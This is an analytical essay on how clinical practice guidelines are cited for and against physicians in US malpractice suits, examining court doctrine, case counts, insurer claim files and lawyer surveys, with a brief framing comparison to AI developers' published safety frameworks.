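# Clinical practice guidelines in malpractice lawsuits, and what they suggest for AI developers' safety frameworks

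## What a clinical guideline is and how it reaches a courtroom

A clinical practice guideline is a written recommendation on how to care for patients with a given condition. Medical societies, government agencies, hospitals and insurers issue guidelines, chiefly to guide physicians towards effective care. In the United States, lawyers also cite them in malpractice suits, in which a patient seeks compensation for harm caused by a physician's carelessness. The patient's lawyer may cite a guideline to show that the physician departed from proper care (inculpatory use), and the physician's lawyer may cite one to show that the care was proper (exculpatory use).

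Medical societies write many of these guidelines, so a guideline used in court often comes from the physician's own professional association. A court may therefore judge physicians by a standard that they or their association wrote. Legal scholars have debated since about 1990 whether guidelines help plaintiffs or defendants more, and whether societies weaken them because of possible lawsuits.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position. Many publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Some laws now require one. Courts have decades of experience with medical guidelines but have hardly begun to deal with safety frameworks.

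### Who writes guidelines, and why

Physicians have had guidelines for more than half a century, but the number grew sharply after the 1970s, when researchers began to compare how physicians practiced in different towns. *The Defensive Effect of Medical Practice Policies in Malpractice Litigation* (Hall, 1991) cites studies of New England communities in which tonsillectomy rates varied sixfold and hysterectomy rates fourfold. Researchers could not explain such wide differences and suspected that physicians operated too often in some places or too seldom in others. In 1989 Congress created a federal agency whose tasks included getting guidelines written. A 1994 review estimated that more than 1,600 existed.

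*Of Swords and Shields* (Mello, 2001) describes the different aims of the organizations that issue guidelines. Professional societies hope to reduce avoidable injuries and useless treatment, and they tend to write broad guidelines that leave room for clinical judgment. They also wanted an authoritative alternative to the guidelines that health insurers use, often with cost in mind, to decide which treatments to pay for. Malpractice insurers issue guidelines because they profit when patients are not harmed. Mello considers their guidelines more authoritative than those of health insurers but less authoritative than those of professional societies.

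The American Medical Association (AMA) chose the word "parameters" for its own guidelines. Its executive vice president, James Todd, explained that a parameter "builds a fence around a subject with a lot of room inside". Physicians had lost much of their control over the standards by which courts judged them, and Havighurst (1991), in *Practice Guidelines as Legal Standards Governing Physician Liability*, thought the larger purpose of their sudden enthusiasm for guidelines was to regain it.

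Guidelines also vary widely in how specific they are. A 1994 federal guideline gave detailed instructions for performing a mammogram, while one the same agency issued a year later gave only general advice on cardiac rehabilitation. Some of this variation comes from differences in the medicine. Anesthetists can handle a wide range of patients in much the same way, so fixed rules suit their work, but nobody can write equally fixed rules for treating depression.

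### Custom as the measure of care

Malpractice is a kind of negligence, and the patient must prove four things: that the physician owed a duty of care, that the physician breached it, that the breach was the proximate cause of the injury (a cause direct enough for the law to count), and that the patient suffered actual damage. A physician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires. Guidelines bear almost entirely on breach. Havighurst therefore expected them to matter in only a minority of suits, noting that most malpractice claims concern plain mistakes, disputed facts, or the cause and size of the harm.

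To decide what care the law requires, courts look to custom, meaning what members of a trade or profession ordinarily do. In most fields custom is only a piece of evidence, and a defendant who followed it can still lose. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeal about tugboats that went to sea without working radio receivers and lost their barges in a storm. Tug owners did not usually supply such radios, but Judge Learned Hand ruled against the tugs' owner anyway. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end say what care requires. Custom is still useful evidence because a trade usually has reasons for the precautions it takes and for those it skips, but a trade may also keep a dangerous habit because it saves money.

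Courts treat physicians more gently. The usual reason, which Hall gives, is that jurors cannot judge for themselves whether a surgeon chose well, so judges instruct them to measure the surgeon by what the profession does. Most states once compared physicians only with others in the same town. They dropped that rule, partly because local physicians would not testify against each other, and now ask what competent physicians in the same specialty would do with similar facilities. At least in theory, physicians therefore set their own legal standard by what they customarily do, which tug owners could not.

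In *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Washington Supreme Court broke with this rule. The plaintiff had seen the same ophthalmologists for nine years and had complained several times about her failing sight. They never measured the pressure in her eyes, a simple test for glaucoma. Nobody disputed that ophthalmologists did not customarily test patients under forty, because glaucoma is so rare at that age, and the defendants won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed, citing *The T.J. Hooper*. It held that the test cost so little, and could prevent so much harm, that the whole specialty was negligent in not making it routine. Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought the court was imposing liability without fault, making a physician who had acted reasonably pay because an innocent patient should not bear the loss.

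Medical societies and insurers then lobbied the state legislature, which passed a statute to restore the old rule. Washington's courts later read the statute as leaving *Helling* in place. *Helling* had little influence elsewhere. Havighurst wrote in 1991 that other courts had not claimed the same power to second-guess the profession, and ten years later Mello still called Washington atypical.

Hall argued that a physician who does as her colleagues do is seldom as safe at trial as she should be. Each side hires an expert, the experts disagree about what the profession does, and each tends to describe what he would have done himself. A doctrine protects physicians who follow a "respectable minority" of the profession, but a plaintiff can get around it by finding an expert who will testify that the minority is not respectable. Hall blamed medicine as much as the courts, because physicians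 had no agreed practice on most questions. Lawyers on both sides use guidelines largely because they give the jury something firmer than one expert's opinion.

### From the page to the jury

Before a jury can consider a guideline, the judge must find it relevant, which under the rules of evidence means that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The guideline has to fit the patient's condition and the treatment in dispute. If the court takes the custom rule literally, an expert must also testify that physicians in fact follow the guideline, because most guideline panels write down what physicians ought to do. Havighurst doubted that courts would insist on this. Mello thought that most guidelines do not reflect prevailing practice, and this was her chief argument against letting plaintiffs use them.

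An expert must also confirm that the document is what it is claimed to be. The rule against hearsay also keeps out statements made outside the courtroom when a party offers them as proof that they are true. A guideline is such a statement, and the panel that wrote it is not in court to be cross-examined. Lawyers usually get guidelines admitted through the learned-treatise exception, whose history Recupero (2008) traces in *Clinical Practice Guidelines as Learned Treatises*. Courts used to let lawyers cite medical texts mainly to discredit an opposing expert who had accepted the text as authoritative, so lawyers coached their experts not to accept any. Under Rule 803(18) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress adopted in 1975 and many states copied, the text itself can serve as proof if an expert testifies that it is a reliable authority or the judge recognizes it as one without testimony.

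Even then, the expert or lawyer only reads passages aloud. Jurors do not receive the guideline as an exhibit, so that they don't overrate it or search the rest of it on their own. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993, federal judges and judges in many states have also examined whether the science behind expert testimony is reliable, which can include how a guideline panel reached its recommendations.

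The rules for admitting guidelines vary by state. Some courts require that the expert relied on the text in forming an opinion, and others admit it only on cross-examination. In *Davenport v. Ephraim McDowell Memorial Hospital* (1988), a Kentucky court admitted a professional society's guidelines even though it declined to consider them a learned treatise. Who issued the guidelines also matters. A Colorado appeals court excluded a malpractice insurer's risk-management guidelines, even though the defendant had signed them, because they came out of an insurance contract and did not reflect a generally recognized standard in the profession.

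A defendant's own documents are easier to get into evidence. In *Price v. Cleveland Clinic Foundation* (1986), a dispute over blood tests in a paternity suit, an Ohio court held that scientific papers an employer used to train its staff were not hearsay when offered against that employer. Recupero infers that if a hospital trains its staff on a guideline, a plaintiff could give the jury the whole written document without relying on the learned-treatise exception.

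Once a guideline is admitted, courts usually treat it as some evidence of the standard of care, which jurors weigh with the other evidence. Following or departing from it does not by itself decide the case. An Ohio court held that compliance with guidelines of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists was not a sufficient defense when the plaintiff's expert testified that the physician had delayed a Caesarean section too long. A Mississippi court ruled for a hospital that had departed from guidelines, including its own, on turning patients every two hours, because turning this patient blocked his airway. Mello reports, however, that many courts have gone further for plaintiffs and presumed that a guideline states the standard, leaving the physician to show why it did not apply. These accounts describe the law up to about 2008. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements of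 the common law many judges follow, has since written its own rule on guidelines.

Physicians have won malpractice cases with the help of guidelines. Mackey and Liang (2011), in *The Role of Practice Guidelines in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, describe a Tennessee case in which a patient died of cardiac arrest three hours after a cardiologist had sent him home. The cardiologist relied on the exercise-test guidelines of two heart associations and won at trial and on appeal. In *Moore v. Baker* (1993) the defendants won without a trial, partly because several medical bodies had rejected the alternative treatment that the patient said her surgeon should have mentioned. In both cases the guidelines were strong evidence, but no rule made compliance decisive. Mackey and Liang therefore overstate what happened when they call this a trend towards guidelines as an affirmative defense, which is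 a defense that defeats the claim if the defendant proves it.

Some societies try to keep their guidelines from being used in court. The American Psychiatric Association, for example, prefaces its guidelines with a statement that they are not meant to serve as a standard of medical care. Recupero thinks such disclaimers may not prevent courts from using guidelines as a standard of care. Mild wording has not always prevented it either. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), an expert for the plaintiff drew on an anesthesiologists' standard that merely "encouraged" the use of carbon dioxide monitors during surgery. The court found that a jury could still use such evidence to decide what a reasonably prudent hospital would have done.

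### What a firm rule costs and earns its writer

Suppose that a society must choose between a firm rule ("do this test on every such patient") and a text so loose that neither side can use it in court. The firm rule helps members who followed it and hurts those who did not. It pays the society, as the guardian of its members' interests, if

q·B + G > (1 − q)·C

Here q is the share of disputed cases in which the physician followed the rule, B is the saving in such a case because the rule protects the defendant, and C is the added loss in a case where the plaintiff can cite the rule against the defendant. G stands for any other gain from the rule, such as fewer injuries, averaged over the disputed cases so that the units match. Solving for q gives the share of compliance at which a firm rule begins to pay:

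q > (C − G) / (B + C)

If B and C are equal and G is zero, a firm rule is worthwhile only when physicians followed it in more than half of the disputed cases. If C is three times B, the threshold rises to three quarters, but if G is also as large as B, it falls back to a half. If G exceeds C, a firm rule is worthwhile even if every defendant broke it.

Scholars writing about guidelines in 1991 in effect disagreed about B and C. Havighurst expected C to be much larger than B. He thought a jury would very likely treat any harmful violation of a guideline as negligence without requiring further proof. Compliance would help a physician less, because the plaintiff could still argue that the guideline was too general for this patient, that custom demanded more than the guideline's minimum, or that the minimum was itself careless. Sympathy for the injured patient and distrust of standards that physicians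 had written for themselves would also count against the physician. He did concede that compliance with an authoritative guideline would impress a jury.

Hall used legal doctrine to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Since the law accepts several respectable ways to practice, he argued, breaking one guideline should prove little, while complying with one should be a sufficient defense. He conceded that courts had not adopted this view. The cases he found gave professional standards no decisive weight, but plaintiffs had invoked the standard in all of them, so he considered it an open question whether a standard could be decisive for a defendant. Brennan, in *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (1991), expected guidelines to be useful to either side and to generate little new litigation. On that view B and C are probably close, and neither is very large.

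If Havighurst was right about juries, we should expect a medical society to soften a rule that physicians follow inconsistently, by changing its title from "standard" to "guideline", replacing "must" with "may", and adding a disclaimer. Hall's article contains a hint of this pressure. John Gartland of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons said that many practitioners wanted standards "so watered down that they're meaningless", and that more specific standards drew louder complaints.

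The other prediction is that some guidelines will become stricter. A society should write a rule as strictly as it can if nearly everyone already complies or if the rule prevents many injuries. Hall gives another reason to be strict, which is that only a precise text protects anybody. A guideline that calls for a procedure when a test result passes a stated number can settle a case. But if it calls for one when chest pain "significantly interferes" with a patient's ordinary activities, as a cardiology guideline did, experts will dispute what that means. Softening a guideline therefore gives up B to escape C. Insurers can raise G directly. By 1989, anesthesiologists in Oregon and Massachusetts were getting discounts of 15 and 20 percent on their malpractice premiums for adhering to guidelines.

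The formula treats q as fixed, although a firm rule may itself persuade more physicians to comply. Its disputed cases must include those that never become lawsuits, because a lawyer who sees that the physician followed the guideline may turn the patient away. Counting only filed suits would make both q and the total saving look too small. Legislatures can also change the formula's terms. A law that lets physicians but not patients cite a guideline sets C at zero, at least on paper.

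Medical societies also have reasons unrelated to courts to write loose guidelines. Havighurst predicted that the profession's own guidelines would be permissive because a society would be reluctant to rule out any practice that an appreciable number of its members used, and would want to protect their clinical freedom. Fear of liability could also make guidelines vague, but vagueness alone cannot show that it was the cause.

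## Counts from published court opinions

In 1991, Havighurst, Hall and Brennan argued mostly from legal doctrine and guesses about juries. Hyams, Shapiro and Brennan (1996) counted actual cases in *Medical Practice Guidelines in Malpractice Litigation*. They searched computerized legal records from January 1980 to May 1994 and found 37 cases that involved guidelines. According to Rosoff (2001), in *Evidence-Based Medicine And the Law*, plaintiffs cited guidelines much more often than defendants did, and succeeded notably more often when they did so.

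Reports of this imbalance were circulating by 1994 and alarmed physicians. Rosoff links that alarm to laws in some states that let only defendants cite certain guidelines, but Maine passed the first such law in 1990 and Minnesota followed in 1992. Physicians' fear of guidelines was therefore influencing legislatures before the count appeared.

### What 37 cases can measure

Thirty-seven cases in a little over fourteen years is between two and three a year for the whole United States. Even if they were a random sample, a percentage calculated from so few cases could be off by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

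A search like this will also miss some opinions if it leaves out any of the words judges may use for the same kind of document, such as standard, parameter, protocol or (in one Alabama case about an obstetrician) technical bulletin. The period also affects the count, because a malpractice case usually takes years to get from treatment to appeal. Most of the 37 probably concerned care that physicians gave before the guidelines of the early 1990s existed. As late as 2001, Rosoff wrote that American courts had only just begun to work out how to deal with guidelines.

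It is also hard to say when a guideline has "succeeded". In one case that Recupero describes, the defendant physician testified before trial that he accepted American College of Surgeons guidelines as authoritative. The court noted that he may have skipped a required procedure, and it left that question for the trial. A researcher might record this as a success for the patient, who had not yet proved anything.

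*Levine v. Rosen* (1992), a Pennsylvania suit over a missed breast cancer, is even harder to classify. The patient cited the American Cancer Society, which recommended yearly mammograms for women aged 50 and over. The physician cited the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, which recommended only "regular" mammograms and left the interval to each physician. The state's Supreme Court allowed both recommendations because enough physicians followed each one. Depending on the researcher's rules, the opinion counts for the plaintiffs, the defendants, or both.

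### Which suits produce an opinion

Most malpractice suits end without a published opinion. The parties settle, the patient drops the suit, or a jury returns a verdict without explaining it. Judges write opinions mainly to decide disputed questions of law, and the published ones come disproportionately from appeals courts. Mello, relying on another paper by Hyams's group, puts published opinions at less than one percent of all suits.

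If every suit were equally likely to produce an opinion, 37 opinions would represent more than 3,700 suits involving guidelines. But whether the physician followed the guideline almost certainly affects that likelihood, and following it could raise or lower the likelihood.

Some of the selection makes plaintiffs' uses of guidelines look more common than they are. Courts never see the cases that lawyers refuse because the physician followed a guideline, and some plaintiffs' lawyers told Hyams's group that a guideline had led them to refuse a case. Appeals may add to this bias. Rosoff points out that parties routinely challenge rulings on new kinds of evidence until higher courts approve them. When a plaintiff uses a guideline in place of the usual testimony about custom, the defendant has good reason to object and later to appeal. A defendant often cites a guideline only to support an expert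 who would have said the same thing without it, so the plaintiff may have less reason to contest it.

Settlement has the opposite effect. When a physician plainly departed from a guideline and the patient was hurt, the insurer has good reason to settle before trial. These settled cases are the plaintiffs' strongest uses of guidelines, and they produce no opinion. If the physician complied and the patient sued anyway, the two sides probably disagree sincerely about whether the guideline fitted this patient, so they are more likely to go to trial and the loser is more likely to appeal.

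An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that physicians followed a guideline in 10,000 disputes and departed from it in another 10,000. Lawyers take 40 percent of the cases in which the physician complied and 80 percent of those in which the physician departed. That leaves 4,000 suits in which the defendant can cite the guideline and 8,000 in which the plaintiff can. Now let the share of suits that end in a published opinion vary, while keeping it below one percent throughout:

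| Departure suits that reach an opinion | Compliance suits that reach an opinion | Opinions with plaintiff's use | Opinions with defendant's use | Share of opinions in which the physician complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 0.25% | 0.5% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 8 | 20 | 71% |

Physicians complied in exactly half of the disputes in every row. A researcher who counted opinions would nevertheless conclude that guidelines favor plaintiffs by two to one, or favor neither side, or favor defendants by five to two, depending only on how many suits of each type settle. In general,

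observed ratio = true ratio × (s_d / s_c)

where the ratios compare plaintiffs' uses with defendants' uses, s_d is the chance that a dispute in which the physician departed from the guideline ends in a published opinion, and s_c is the same chance for a dispute in which the physician complied. Nobody can recover the true ratio from opinions alone, because opinions do not reveal s_d or s_c. For the same reason, opinions cannot supply q, the compliance share on which the case for a firm rule depends.

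Insurers' files give a partial check because they include claims that settled. In the sample that Hyams's group examined, plaintiffs' uses of guidelines also outnumbered defendants' uses, by twelve to four, so settlement probably doesn't explain the plaintiffs' lead in the published opinions. The files still leave out cases that lawyers refused, and the uses missing for that reason would all have helped physicians. Plaintiffs therefore probably did cite guidelines more often than defendants in the suits that went ahead, but that doesn't mean guidelines harmed physicians more than they helped them.

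Selection also affects the success rate, probably in the plaintiffs' favor. Plaintiffs' lawyers, unlike defendants, choose which cases to bring, and a strong guideline is one reason to bring one. The defendants who cite a guideline in court are mostly those whose compliance did not deter the plaintiff, usually because the plaintiff's lawyer had found an expert willing to say that the guideline was not enough. The Ohio obstetrician in the Caesarean case was in that position. Even a guideline that protected nearly every physician who followed it could therefore often fail as a defense in published opinions.

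### What judges' reasons show

Opinions are much better evidence of how judges think about guidelines. Rosoff lists several roles a court could give one. It could accept the guideline as evidence of what physicians customarily do, or of what a respectable minority of them do. It could also accept it as evidence of reasonable prudence, as a court following *Helling* might, or of acceptable practice, whether or not many physicians have adopted it. The strongest role would be to adopt the guideline as the legal standard itself, which Rosoff thought would require a statute.

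The choice among these roles can decide a case. Some panels write down what experienced physicians already agree on, and their guidelines work much like expert testimony about custom. Other panels start from data on patients' outcomes and may conclude that physicians order too many tests. If a physician follows such a guideline while most colleagues still order the test, the guideline is little help in a court that asks about custom. It could help more in a court that asks about prudence, or under the respectable-minority rule if a well-established society issued it. As more physicians adopt the guideline, it becomes evidence of custom, so a text that is nearly useless to a defendant one year can be valuable ten years later. A count that covers fourteen years mixes these situations together.

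Judges also consider who wrote a text and why. In *O'Brien v. Angley*, the Ohio Supreme Court refused to admit a medical journal's editorial on departing from the instructions packaged with drugs, because its author had litigation in mind. A federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a medical book that the defendant physician had written himself, because presenting it as a learned treatise could prejudice the jury. If other courts follow this ruling and *Price*, a text that a defendant wrote or adopted will be easier to use against the defendant than for the defendant.

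A text may be used as evidence against a physician who did not know it. The Minnesota Supreme Court admitted a hospital accreditation manual in a suit against physicians who said they were not familiar with it, though it contained guidelines relevant to care at the hospital where they practiced. Recupero chose cases like these to illustrate points of law for expert witnesses, so a tally of them would not show which side usually wins.

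Readers can seldom tell, even from a detailed opinion, whether the guideline changed the result. In the Tennessee case about the cardiologist who sent a patient home, the appeals judges explained why the jury could hear the heart associations' guidelines, but they could not say why the jury found for the cardiologist, since jurors may have believed his experts for other reasons.

A count can also understate the influence of a single opinion. Once an appeals court rules that juries may hear a certain type of guideline, trial judges in that state follow the ruling and lawyers settle later cases with it in mind, so fewer people have a reason to appeal the point. A decline in opinions about guidelines could therefore mean that courts now accept them without argument.

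### Judgments from India and claims from Britain

Sethi and Shringarpure's *Can Research Articles Published in Medical Journals be Used as Expert Evidence* (2025) examines Indian negligence rulings in which either side cited a medical journal. Indian courts follow the English *Bolam* test, under which physicians are not negligent if they acted in a way that a responsible body of physicians accepts as proper, even if others disagree. English courts later added, in *Bolitho*, that the accepted practice must have a logical basis, but Indian courts have not generally adopted this condition. Patients in India have trouble finding physicians who will testify against a colleague, as American patients once did, and journal articles can partly replace that testimony.

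The researchers searched a legal database and the website of the Delhi Medical Council, which disciplines physicians, for rulings up to 2020. They found 26, the oldest from 2004. Sixteen came from consumer courts, where patients can claim compensation for poor service. Physicians won seven of the 26 cases, or 27 percent. In nine cases the published articles were the only evidence the court considered, and in three the court rejected a medical board's opinion and relied on articles instead.

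The 27 percent combines cases in which the patient cited an article with cases in which the physician did, so it doesn't measure how often citing journals succeeded for either side. The study also has no comparison group of negligence rulings without journal citations, and physicians may have lost just as often in those. Even if the sample were random, it is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 46 percent. Sethi and Shringarpure note that their figure is much higher than the roughly 6 percent of American cases that ended in a jury verdict for the physician, but the American figure comes from insurance claims, many of which never reached a verdict. Their paper also says that Hyams's group surveyed 578 doctors, but the people surveyed were lawyers.

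Their evidence from Britain is more limited. They cite an analysis by Carter and colleagues of 15 negligence claims in one large National Health Service trust. They report the result as 3 of 15, but don't make clear whether the 3 are claims in which guidelines played a part or claims the physician won. The sample was of claims, not judgments, and the claims were not consecutive, so the 20 percent may partly reflect how the researchers chose them.

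The Indian study is only indirectly relevant to guidelines. A few courts relied on guidelines, including some from the Indian health ministry and the World Health Organization, but most of the cited texts were research articles. Guidelines describe what a physician should have done, whereas research articles can help a physician by suggesting that the bad outcome could have happened even with careful treatment. The Gauhati High Court ruled for a physician whose patient had become pregnant after a sterilization, because published data showed that the operation sometimes fails. The Delhi Medical Council cleared a physician accused of negligence over a prenatal scan, citing literature reporting that 30 to 40 percent of scans may miss a certain heart defect.

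Indian judges also seem to have examined the texts less closely than American judges sometimes do. Sethi and Shringarpure report that no court in their sample questioned whether a cited article or guideline was sound. In *Meschino v. North American Drager*, by contrast, a federal appeals court in the United States refused to treat articles as reliable merely because a respected magazine had published them. Sethi and Shringarpure also found no relationship between the outcomes and each journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite its articles. With 26 cases, and no impact factor for 13 of the journals, they could have detected only a very strong relationship.

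## Insurance claim files and the survey of malpractice lawyers

Insurers' files, unlike published opinions, include claims that settled. For *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (1995), Hyams and colleagues searched the files of two American insurers for guidelines and sent a questionnaire to malpractice lawyers. In 2001, Mello considered the files and the survey the most reliable evidence on how plaintiffs and defendants used guidelines.

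### Seventeen claims

The researchers reviewed 259 claims that the insurers had opened between 1990 and 1992. They took every obstetric and anesthesia claim and a random sample of the rest. Guidelines played a part in 17 of the 259, or 6.6 percent. They were used against the physician in 12 claims and in the physician's favor in 4, and the researchers could not classify the other one.

The 6.6 percent is probably too high for malpractice claims in general, because the sample overrepresents obstetrics and anesthesia, which had some of the best-known guidelines of the time. Two other features of the study lower the figure. Some claims were still open, and a lawyer may not bring up a guideline until the experts prepare their testimony. An insurer's employee could also settle a claim because of a guideline without writing that in the file. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 4 to 10 percent.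 Still, guidelines seem to have mattered in only a small minority of claims, as Havighurst had predicted in 1991.

Hyams and colleagues also looked for physician and patient characteristics associated with the use of a guideline. They found only one, a longer relationship between physician and patient (p = 0.021, which means that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about twice in a hundred tries). This finding deserves little weight, because testing ten unrelated characteristics would produce at least one such result by luck about one time in five, and 17 claims are too few to settle the matter.

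Trade publications interpreted the same 17 claims differently. Relias Media's *Guidelines don't boost potential for litigation* used them to reassure clinicians who feared guidelines, and reported that in four claims the guidelines had "exonerated" the defendants. But the researchers had counted how the lawyers used each guideline, and a physician can cite a guideline and still lose, so those four defendants may not have won. The 17 claims also can't show whether guidelines increase litigation. That would require comparing claim rates before and after a guideline appeared, or between physicians who had one and physicians who didn't.

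### Whose guidelines the lawyers used

According to Mello, the guidelines used came most often from professional societies, individual hospitals and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists accounted for 28.4 percent and hospitals' own protocols for 22.7 percent. The Joint Commission and the American Medical Association each supplied 6.8 percent.

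These percentages cannot be shares of the 17 claims, because no whole number out of 17 comes to 28.4 percent. The smallest total that fits them all is 88, so they probably describe cases or answers that the lawyers reported in the survey. If so, obstetricians have the largest share partly because patients sue them often.

The two medical associations and the hospitals together account for 58 percent of the guidelines that lawyers used. Most were therefore self-set standards, written by the physician's own profession or by the kind of institution where the physician worked. The percentages don't show whether these guidelines helped physicians more or less often than guidelines from outside bodies did.

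### What the lawyers reported

The researchers mailed their questionnaire to 960 randomly selected malpractice lawyers, and 578 of them (60 percent) replied. Some of the questions went to the whole group and others concerned only plaintiffs' lawyers:

| Lawyers' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Had at least one case a year in which a guideline played a role | 48% |
| Had at least one case a year in which it played an important role | 36% |
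| A guideline influenced a decision to settle | 27% |
| A guideline influenced a judge or jury in the past year | 22% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers: a guideline influenced a decision to bring a case | 31% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers: a guideline influenced a decision not to take a case | 26% |

The survey's 48 percent is a share of lawyers, while the 6.6 percent from the insurers' files is a share of claims. A lawyer who handles ten claims a year, each with a 6.6 percent chance of involving a guideline, has a 49 percent chance of seeing at least one such claim that year. The two figures are therefore consistent if a typical respondent handled about ten claims a year.

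Lawyers who had never come across a guideline also had less reason to fill in the form. If none of the 382 who didn't reply had a case involving a guideline, the true share would be 29 percent. The survey also relied on the lawyers' memories, and they could only guess at some points, such as what had swayed a jury. Rosoff, citing the group's 1996 paper, reports that about half of the lawyers were aware of guidelines. If that is a separate finding, almost every lawyer who knew of guidelines also had a case involving one each year. It may instead be the same finding as the 48 percent.

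Of the 578 lawyers, 178 thought that the use of guidelines was increasing, 7 thought it was decreasing, and most saw no clear trend. Lawyers who did more than half their work in malpractice used guidelines more than the others, and no other characteristic made a difference.

The lawyers also estimated that, once a suit is under way, guidelines are likely to help the plaintiff in 54 percent of cases and the defendant in 22.7 percent. *Clinical pathways get mixed results in court*, a 1997 trade report, presents these figures as shares of lawyers who had used guidelines for each purpose, but the study's own summary gives them as shares of cases. Only shares of cases can be compared with the insurers' files. The lawyers' estimates favor plaintiffs by 2.4 to 1, a little less than the 3 to 1 in the files.

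### How much sixteen claims can show

Without the claim that nobody could classify, 12 of 16 uses, or 75 percent, were inculpatory. The exact 95 percent interval for the true share runs from the lowest share at which 12 or more out of 16 would still turn up 2.5 percent of the time to the highest share at which 12 or fewer would. Writing p for the share of all guideline uses that are inculpatory, the two limits solve

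P(12 or more of 16, given p) = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.48

P(12 or fewer of 16, given p) = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.93

A share of 48 percent would mean slightly more exculpatory than inculpatory uses, and a share of 93 percent would mean about thirteen inculpatory uses for each exculpatory one. If the two uses were equally common, 16 claims would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about one time in thirteen, which is too often to rule out an even balance by the usual statistical test from the files alone.

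Minor classification decisions also matter in such a small sample. If the researchers had classified two of the twelve inculpatory claims the other way, the split would have been 10 to 6 instead of 12 to 4. The interval also assumes the 16 claims were drawn at random from all claims involving guidelines, but they were not, because the sample included every claim from two specialties.

The survey of hundreds of lawyers from many practices also suggests that plaintiffs used guidelines more than defendants did. It is less independent of the claim files than it looks, because insurers usually open a file when a patient makes a claim, and the lawyers' estimates concern suits already under way. If a guideline had its main effect before anyone made a claim, both methods would miss it.

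### Cases that lawyers turn away

A plaintiff's lawyer in the United States usually works for a share of any money the patient recovers, and pays for the experts up front. If the case fails, the lawyer loses that money, so lawyers choose their cases carefully. Shepherd (2014), in *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, surveyed lawyers across the country about how they choose. More than three quarters of them rejected over 90 percent of the cases they screened. *Medical Practice Guidelines*, written by a plaintiffs' lawyer for Day on Torts, recommends using guidelines to judge the care that a potential client received.

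Hyams and colleagues concluded from their survey that guidelines which seem to favor the physician lead lawyers not to sue. Insurers' files don't record patients whom lawyers turn away because the physician followed the guideline, and this is the main reason to doubt that their three-to-one count measures the balance of harm and benefit.

An invented example shows how the balance could reverse. Suppose 100 injured patients consult lawyers about treatment that a guideline covers. Physicians followed the guideline in 60 cases and departed from it in 40. Lawyers turn away a quarter of each group because the injuries are too small to justify the cost of a suit. They also turn away most of the remaining patients whose physicians followed the guideline.

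| | Physician followed the guideline | Physician departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who consult a lawyer | 60 | 40 |
| Turned away because the injury is too small | 15 | 10 |
| Turned away because the physician followed the guideline | 35 | 0 |
| Claims that reach the insurer | 10 | 30 |

The insurer's files would show 30 uses of the guideline against physicians and 10 for them, the same three-to-one ratio as in the real sample. If we also count the 35 patients whom lawyers turned away because of the guideline, the guideline helped physicians 45 times and hurt them 30 times, a ratio of three to two in their favor.

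Eight hidden cases would be enough to bring the real sample to an even balance, because 4 + 8 = 12. If lawyers in the early 1990s had rejected nine patients in ten, as most of Shepherd's lawyers did two decades later, they would have turned away about 2,300 patients in addition to the 259 who filed claims. A guideline would have had to be the deciding reason for only about one in 290 of those rejections.

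The survey also allows a rough estimate of how many such cases there were. If cases of a certain kind reach lawyers at random, and every lawyer has the same average of m a year, the share of lawyers who see at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−m). The 48 percent with a guideline case then implies 65 cases a year per 100 lawyers. By the lawyers' estimates, the guidelines were inculpatory in 54 percent of these cases and exculpatory in 22.7 percent, or about 35 and 15 cases. The 26 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers who had declined a case implies about 30 declined cases per 100 plaintiffs' lawyers. Adding those to the exculpatory uses gives 45, which is more than the 35 inculpatory uses.

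That estimate has several weaknesses. The 48 percent includes defense lawyers, who don't decline cases for the same reasons as plaintiffs' lawyers. If one patient consults three lawyers, each may report turning away the same case. Most importantly, the lawyers said only that a guideline had influenced their decision. The lawyers in Shepherd's study gave insufficient damages and the cost of litigation as their main reasons for rejecting cases, and over half would refuse even a nearly certain win if they expected damages below $250,000. A guideline did little for a physician whose patient had a $50,000 injury, since most lawyers would have refused that case anyway. Physicians who follow guidelines may also be more careful in general, so some of the patients turned away would have lost even without the guideline.

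The cases that lawyers declined still change what the evidence implies for a medical society deciding whether to write a firm rule. The share of disputes in which the physician complied, q, is 25 percent in the 16 claims from the insurers' files. At that share, a firm rule with no other benefit is worthwhile only if the saving in a case of compliance is more than three times the added loss in a case of departure. In the rough estimate from the survey, q is 56 percent, and the rule is worthwhile even if the saving is slightly smaller than the loss. A society that looked only at its members' claim files would therefore have more reason to soften its rules than one that could also see the suits that were never filed. Physicians hear about colleagues who lost a suit because of a guideline, but almost never about patients whom a lawyer turned away.

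A firm guideline could also produce new claims. Mello cites the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which compared New York hospital records from 1984 with the malpractice claims that followed. There was one claim for every seven injuries caused by negligence, and about 85 percent of claims came from patients who had not been injured by negligence. For every 100 claims, then, there were 700 negligent injuries, of which only about 15 led to a claim. If a guideline helped lawyers tell good care from bad, they might drop many of the 85 weak claims, but they could also take up some of the 685 injuries that nobody had pursued.

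Hyams and colleagues expected guidelines to sort claims in this way, and Mello thought more suits over real negligence would be desirable because more patients would get compensation. Physicians who give good care would gain from such sorting, but the profession as a whole could pay more because injuries that never lead to a claim far outnumber weak claims. Some of this was already happening, since 31 percent of the plaintiffs' lawyers surveyed had brought a case because of a guideline.

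### Later evidence

Physicians now have many more guidelines than when the two insurers opened these claims, and lawyers can find those guidelines more easily, so the 6.6 percent figure may be far too low today. The three-to-one ratio may also have changed in either direction, so it is risky to quote the 1990–1992 figures as current.

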